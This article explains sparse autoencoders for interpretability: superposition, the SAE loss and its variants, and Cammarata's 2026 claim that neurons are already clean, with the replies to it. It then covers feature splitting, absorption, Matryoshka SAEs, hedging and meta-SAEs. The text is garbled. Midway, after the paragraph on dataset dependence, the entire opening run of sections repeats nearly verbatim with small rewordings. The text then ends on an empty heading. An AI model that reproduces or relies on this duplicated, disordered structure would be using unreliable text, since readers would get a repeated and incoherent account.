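# Limits and critiques of sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition

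## What sparse autoencoders are for, and three views of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers representing the state of one layer as the model processes one piece of text. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or the apostrophe in a possessive. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour from the workings of its parts.

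The obvious parts to start with are the neurons, the units of a layer that each output one number. Some neurons are easy to interpret, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on inputs with no visible connection. In the best-known case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models also have polysemantic neurons, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists polysemanticity as a pervasive challenge in current systems.

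### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. The standard explanation assumes that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition occurs in very small networks. Their toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers, h = Wx, then estimates the original features with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

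A network with only two neurons can represent three features by pointing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It reads each feature back by measuring how far the activation vector h points along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers the right features at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel and the network recovers nothing. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference.

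Whether the interference is worth accepting depends on how rare the features are. If each of three features is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active about 13.5 percent of the time and two or more about 0.7 percent, so collisions hardly matter. If each is active half the time, collisions happen on half of all inputs. The trained networks kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when features were dense, and packed in extra ones when features were sparse. For three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions, the triangle is the best arrangement. A purely linear network never gains from packing in extra features, because it has no ReLU to clear away the small errors.

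Each of the three feature directions has a clear meaning, but neither of the two neurons does. The first neuron is positive for feature one and negative for the other two, so a value of −0.5 could mean feature two or feature three. The second neuron distinguishes feature two from feature three but does not respond to feature one.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is a rotation, where two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. Both neurons are then polysemantic, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

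### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer holds its features in superposition, recovering those features means finding a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of only a few of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix M and adds a bias b, which gives one number for each hidden unit of the SAE. These hidden units are called latents, and there are more of them than x has dimensions. (The word "feature" is often used for them too, but whether latents and features match is the main thing in dispute.) An activation function then silences most of the latents. Cunningham and colleagues used ReLU, so that the latent values are c = ReLU(Mx + b). The decoder gives each latent a direction f and adds the directions up in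 proportion to the latent values, so that the reconstruction is x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total latent activity and is weighted by α. Without the penalty, a wide hidden layer could copy its input in countless ways, and nothing would favour readable ones. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of the directions, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by making f longer and c smaller.

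This penalty also pulls down the values of latents that should be strongly active. Two later activation functions avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. It is used with a penalty on how many latents are active instead of how large their values are. None of these versions has a loss term for what the model does with a direction or for whether a person can understand it.

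Two numbers measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations from a small number of active latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, calculated as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total squared deviation from the mean. Allowing more active latents nearly always improves the reconstruction, so neither number means much without the other. To measure how readable the latents are, researchers commonly use an auto-interpretability score. A language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score measures how well the predictions fit the actual activity.

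A linear probe is a simpler alternative to an SAE. It is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, fitted on labelled examples to detect a concept, such as whether text is in French. A k-sparse probe may use only k latents or k neurons. If a probe restricted to one latent detects French as well as a full probe does, the SAE has captured that concept in a single latent.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation is a sparse sum of the model's unknown "ground truth" directions, and they want a dictionary that contains a close match for each direction. They hope to find it without labels, by training only for sparsity and reconstruction. Their 2023 latents had higher auto-interpretability scores than the layer's own axes, random directions or standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank with depth and nearly vanished by the final layer. In vision, *The Missing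 Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that SAEs on that network's early layers found curve detectors that single neurons had not revealed, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

### Three views

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from later results. Some hold that SAEs recover, imperfectly, real features that exist as directions in the model. They think the early results gave a first look at these directions, and that the faults found later come from dictionaries that are too small, training data that are too narrow or a loss that is slightly wrong, so a bad SAE is a reason to build a better one. This view relies on a theory that a model's knowledge breaks down into atomic features, each with its own direction. Its holders also take superposition as given. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend the idea from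 activations to the weights between features, and call it a central issue for understanding a model's circuits in general rather than one example at a time.

Others regard an SAE as one useful tool among several. They treat a decoder direction as a hypothesis about what the model might represent, to be checked by other means. They do not expect the list of latents to be complete or to be the only reasonable one, and they judge an SAE by whether it helps with a task more than the alternatives do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied roughly the same standard when it cut back its SAE research in 2025. People who hold this view have no reason to stop using SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, lists SAE suites for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

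The newest view is that there is little superposition, and so little need for sparse autoencoders to undo it. Its best-known advocate is Nick Cammarata, who is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He previously worked with Chris Olah on the InceptionV1 studies that made polysemantic neurons famous.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposes as a "working hypothesis" that he and others misread the original evidence. When they first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now blames architectural flaws that made the later layers overflow and weak tools that made the result look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary architectural improvements developed since, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons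 easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is probably the more informative experiment. If networks use superposition when they lack capacity, the small ones should represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. He reports that they use coarser concepts instead, with a single car neuron where a larger network has many neurons for particular kinds of car.

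Some famous examples have also been reinterpreted. The cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to the summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). In another well-known example, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to use. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

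A clean retrained network does not establish what was happening in the messy one. Cammarata responds that he also retrained the original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them expand into neighbouring features rather than arbitrary ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* is in tension with this account, though it does not directly contradict him because it concerns the early layers. Anyone who examined only individual neurons in those layers would have missed some of the curve detectors.

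The essay's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's output in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, an OpenAI project he started found in 2023 that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up related patterns as it trains. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

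That example shows how much the result depends on how a neuron's functions are counted. Someone who had watched the neuron grow would say it has one function with an offshoot, while someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and he asks readers to treat them as a rough indication.

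The essay spread quickly and drew criticism. *Media Monitor* reports three objections from the MIT Technology Review piece. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

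In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper with Cammarata among its authors, reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only this description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The judge's token-by-token simulation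 of the neuron's strong firings recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy contrast. A description as loose as "American places" would pass for a neuron that fires on Colorado. The 73 percent comes from a harder test. The headline figures are for neurons alone, so they do not establish whether neurons are special. Arbitrary directions in the same space might also turn out fairly sparse and describable, and Tigges and colleagues include a set of random-direction baselines to address this.

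The sparsity result has had the closest outside check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grow, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest Gemma therefore needs an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, while an SAE typically has tens or hundreds of active latents. This comparison favors the SAE, because its reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a "shared expert", a sub-network that is always on, which they left untouched. Including it in the count raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8 to about 18 percent.

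testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different worry, that results like these depend on the texts behind them. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. This seems right to me as a matter of method for any safety use, where the unfamiliar input is the one that counts.

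## What sparse autoencoders are for, and three views of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the state of one layer as the model processes one piece of text. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or the apostrophe in a possessive. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by how its parts work.

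The obvious parts to start with are neurons, the single units of a layer, each of which outputs one number. Some neurons are easy to interpret, but many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on inputs with no visible connection. In the best-known case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models also have polysemantic neurons, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists polysemanticity as a pervasive challenge in current systems.

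### Superposition

In the standard explanation, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and the working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space. Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition happens in very small networks. Its toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers, h = Wx, and then estimates the original features as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

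A network with two neurons can represent three features by pointing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, it measures how far the activation vector h points along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU the right features remain but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel and all three readings are 0. Elhage and colleagues call these errors interference.

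Whether it is worth storing more features than there are dimensions depends on how rare the features are. If each of three features is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active about 13.5 percent of the time and two or more about 0.7 percent, so collisions hardly matter. If each is active half the time, collisions happen on half of all inputs. The trained networks kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when features were dense, but packed in extra ones when features were sparse. For three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle. A purely linear network never gains by packing in extra features, because it has no ReLU to clear away the small errors.

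Each of the three directions represents a single feature, but both neurons respond to more than one. The first neuron is positive for feature one and negative for the other two, so a value of −0.5 could mean feature two or feature three. The second neuron distinguishes feature two from feature three and stays at zero for feature one.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they look. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is a rotation. If a layer has room for two features, and the features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons are polysemantic.

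### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer holds its features in superposition, undoing the superposition means finding a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of just a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic method for finding these directions.

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix M and adds a bias b, which gives one number for each hidden unit of the SAE. Researchers call these hidden units latents, and there are more of them than x has dimensions. (Many papers call them features too, but whether latents and features match is the main thing in dispute.) An activation function then silences most of the latents. Cunningham and colleagues used ReLU, so that the latent values are c = ReLU(Mx + b). The decoder gives each latent a direction f and adds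 the directions up in proportion to the latent values, so that the reconstruction is x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by α. Without this penalty, a wide hidden layer could copy its input in countless ways, and training would not favour the interpretable ones. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of the directions, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making c sparser, by making f longer and c smaller.

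This penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be strongly active. Two later activation functions avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the others to zero. It is used with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their values. None of these versions has a loss term for what the model does with a direction or whether a person can understand it.

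Two numbers describe an SAE's sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, or one minus the squared error divided by the total squared deviation from the mean. Allowing more active latents nearly always improves the reconstruction, so either number means little without the other. To measure how understandable latents are, researchers commonly use an auto-interpretability score. A language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score measures how well the predictions match the actual activity.

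A linear probe is a simpler alternative to an SAE. Researchers collect labelled examples of a concept, such as French and non-French text, and fit a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that distinguishes the two. A k-sparse probe may use only k latents or k neurons. If a probe restricted to one latent detects French as well as a full probe does, the SAE has captured the concept in that one latent.

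Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of the model's unknown "ground truth" directions. They hope that training for sparsity and reconstruction, without labels, will find a dictionary with a close match for each direction. Their 2023 latents earned higher auto-interpretability scores than the layer's own axes, random directions or standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank with depth and had almost gone by the final layer. In vision, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that SAEs on that network's early layers found curve detectors that had not been visible in single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts.

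### Three views

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from later work. Some hold that SAEs recover real features, but imperfectly. On this view, the directions exist in the model and the early results gave a first look at them. The faults found later come from dictionaries that are too small, training data that are too narrow or a loss that is slightly wrong, so they are reasons to build better SAEs. This view relies on a theory that a model's knowledge breaks down into atomic features, each with its own direction. It also treats superposition as a fact about real models, as does *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), which extends the idea from activations to weights and calls it a central issue for understanding a model's circuits in general, beyond single examples.

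Others regard an SAE as one useful tool among several. They treat a decoder direction as a hypothesis about what the model might represent, to be checked by other means. They do not expect the list of latents to be complete or to be the only reasonable one, and they judge an SAE by whether it helps with a task more than the alternatives do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied roughly this standard when it cut back its SAE research in 2025. People who hold this view have no reason to stop using SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, lists SAE suites for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

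The newest view is that neural networks have little superposition, so there is little need for sparse autoencoders to undo it. Its best-known advocate, Nick Cammarata, worked with Chris Olah on the InceptionV1 studies that made polysemantic neurons famous. He is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata offers the "working hypothesis" that he and others misread the original evidence. When they first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary architectural improvements developed since, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's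 neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is probably the more telling experiment. If networks use superposition when they run out of room, the small ones should combine unrelated concepts. He reports that they use coarser concepts instead, such as a single car neuron where a larger network has many neurons for particular kinds of car.

There are also new interpretations of the famous examples. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In another well-known example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, storing it for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

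A clean retrained network does not show what was happening in the messy original. Cammarata responds that he also retrained the original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them expand to cover reasonable, neighbouring features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* is in tension with this account. It concerns the early layers, so it does not directly contradict him, but anyone reading only the neurons there would have missed some of the curve detectors.

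The essay's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's output in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function and about 7 percent have two related functions, which leaves 2 to 4 percent that he and his colleagues do not yet understand. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining messiness to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

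Someone who had watched that neuron develop would say it has one function with an offshoot, while someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and he asks readers to treat them as a rough indication.

The essay spread quickly and drew objections, which *Media Monitor* relays from the MIT Technology Review piece. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations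 of neurons matter is still an open question.

More systematic measurements came in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper with Cammarata among its authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text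 with 95 percent accuracy. The judge's token-by-token simulation of the neuron's strong firings reversed 73 percent of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy contrast. A description as loose as "American places" would probably pass for a neuron that fires on Colorado. The 73 percent figure comes from a harder test. Arbitrary directions in the same space might also be fairly sparse and describable, in which case neurons would not be special. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, which are the right kind of control, but the headline figures cover only neurons and cannot show on their own whether neurons differ from other directions.

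*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides an outside check on sparsity. It held the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. As models in the Gemma 3 family grow, the share of neurons they need falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest Gemma has 62 layers, so it needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer, while an SAE typically has tens or hundreds of active latents. This comparison favors the SAE, because its reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when the count includes its "shared expert", an always-on sub-network that they left untouched. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, compared with 7.8 percent without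 the shared expert.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, has a different worry, that results like these depend on the texts behind them. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. For safety work that is a serious gap, because the inputs that matter most there are often the unfamiliar ones.

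Support has also come from outside Goodfire, from Shone and Dunlap (2026) in Anthropic's fellows programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has one function when judged by its output. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, so a vector that mixed two unrelated concepts would add both whenever the neuron fired. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually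 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if all of this holds up, it concerns neurons, and a language model can also represent features in its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The stream's axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, apply the inverse to the next weights, and have exactly the same model. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs mainly on the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons writing into a stream of about 5,400 dimensions. If even a small fraction of those neurons have distinct meanings, the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, which is how superposition is ordinarily defined.

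## Do SAE latents match the model's own features?

An SAE trained on a model's residual stream will return a set of directions whether or not the model uses them. Researchers don't know the model's true features, so they can only check the match indirectly. They can test which latents respond to a property that the model clearly represents. They can also compare SAEs with different sizes or random seeds, which should largely agree if they have found the model's features.

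### Feature splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAE latents on spelling. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name the first letter of a word, and fitted a linear probe for each letter to the model's activations at that word. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the model.

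In one SAE, two latents matched the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace the single latent that a smaller SAE would have.

Splitting like this may do no harm. Both latents are easy to find and describe, and together they cover the letter. Someone studying capitalisation would probably prefer two latents, while someone studying spelling might prefer one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more concerned about splitting. If an SAE has latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, it leaves out a concept that the model may well use. The direction for punctuation is then present only as a shared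 component of the narrower latents.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is a more serious problem, because the general latent still exists and appears to work. In another Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, fires instead.

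Latent 1085 points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

To check whether the model relies on this component, Chanin and colleagues switched off latents and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, what remained had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting its "starts with S" information from the latent for "short". Anyone who had labelled latent 6510 from its strongest examples would not have learned of this gap from them. The same gap in a latent for deceptive behaviour would be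 a serious problem.

To measure how common this is, they counted a case only if no latent for the letter activated, the probe still identified the letter correctly, and one other latent aligned with the probe had a much larger effect than the rest. Even with these strict criteria, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. First letters form an unusually clear hierarchy, with thousands of words in 26 categories, so the rates may not apply to vaguer concepts.

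Absorption happens because of the loss that SAEs are trained to minimize. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features at right angles to each other, each firing at strength 1. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Then they made one feature the child of another, so that it fired only when its parent did. The parent fired alone on 20 percent of inputs and with the child on another 5 percent.

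If each feature has its own latent, the parent latent is active on 25 percent of inputs and the child latent on 5 percent, for an average of 0.30 active latents per input. Under absorption, the child latent's direction becomes a blend of parent and child, so it can represent both features on that 5 percent by itself. The parent latent then fires only on the other 20 percent, and the average falls to 0.25.

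If the loss penalises total activity (the L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents, the saving is smaller. Decoder directions have length 1, so the blended direction is (parent + child)/√2, and the child latent must fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild both features. The two costs per input are:

- separate latents: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30
- absorption: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27

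Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but absorption has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Training can also reach absorption gradually. If the child latent takes on a fraction δ of the parent's direction, the penalty on inputs with both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which keeps falling as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

Loosening the hierarchy weakens the effect but does not remove it. When Chanin and colleagues let the child feature appear without its parent 5 percent of the time, the parent latent still had an activation of only 0.67 when both features were present.

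The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE replace the latents for specific concepts with one latent for their shared category. *HiPACE* (2026) compares a single latent for fruit with separate latents for apple, banana and pear. If k members of a category are active at once, the shared latent reduces the number of active latents by k − 1 but omits what is distinctive about each member. If that distinctive part has size α, the shared latent gives a lower training loss once the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

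### Matryoshka SAEs

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann and colleagues ordered the latents and trained the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation on their own, and likewise the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of these five nested dictionaries. They named the design Matryoshka SAE, after Russian nesting dolls. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. If the first latent did not activate on "short", no other latent in the smallest dictionary could supply the missing direction, so that dictionary's error would rise.

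On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a form of TopK in which the number of active latents can vary between tokens. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained 70 percent of the variance rather than 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train. *C²R* (2026) reports that adding a training term that rewards consistency across inputs also reduces splitting and absorption, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

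Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that nesting has a drawback. The inner dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs, and the narrower an SAE is, the more its latents mix features together, which they call hedging. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent feature and a child feature that accompanies it a fifth of the time. The latent learned a mixture of about four parts parent to one part child, because a direction that partly captures both features gives a lower squared error than one that matches a single feature exactly. They still detected some hedging in SAEs with 65,536 latents.

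Hedging adds part of the child feature to the parent latent, while absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can partly cancel. When Chanin and colleagues gave a Matryoshka SAE's inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, it outperformed both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, though both errors remained. A tenfold drop in absorption is still worth losing two points of explained variance, and it is strong evidence that the worst of the problem comes from the standard loss and could be fixed.

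### Are the latents complete and atomic?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether an SAE of any size could give the definitive list of a model's features. Such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no item breaks down into simpler ones.

They tested completeness by "stitching" together SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They inserted a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and checked the reconstruction. It improves if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure". Latents like these tended to improve the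 reconstruction. Adding the new latents also helped at each later doubling they showed, up to 12,288 latents.

That result does little to undermine the view that SAEs recover real features, since a small dictionary has to leave something out. A bigger problem for that view is that some latents in the larger SAEs looked like combinations of several latents in the smaller ones, so they may not be atomic. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes as six features. An SAE with nine latents can give each pairing, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that each input activates one latent instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours this even though the SAE has learned nothing new.

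To look for such compounds, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

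The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what makes each latent distinctive may lie in the remainder. A model might also treat Einstein as a single feature and place it near "scientist" because the two have similar consequences, so a meta-SAE's ability to split a direction does not prove that the model splits it too. The capital E, however, looks very much like absorption, because the Einstein latent carries a spelling direction just as the latent for "short" did. If so, the two criticisms overlap, and the same remedy should help with both. Bussmann and colleagues did find that Matryoshka SAE latents share less of their directions with each other than standard SAE latents do.

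Leask and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, and they leave open whether a definitive list of features exists. They advise trying several sizes of SAE and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Different seeds, different latents

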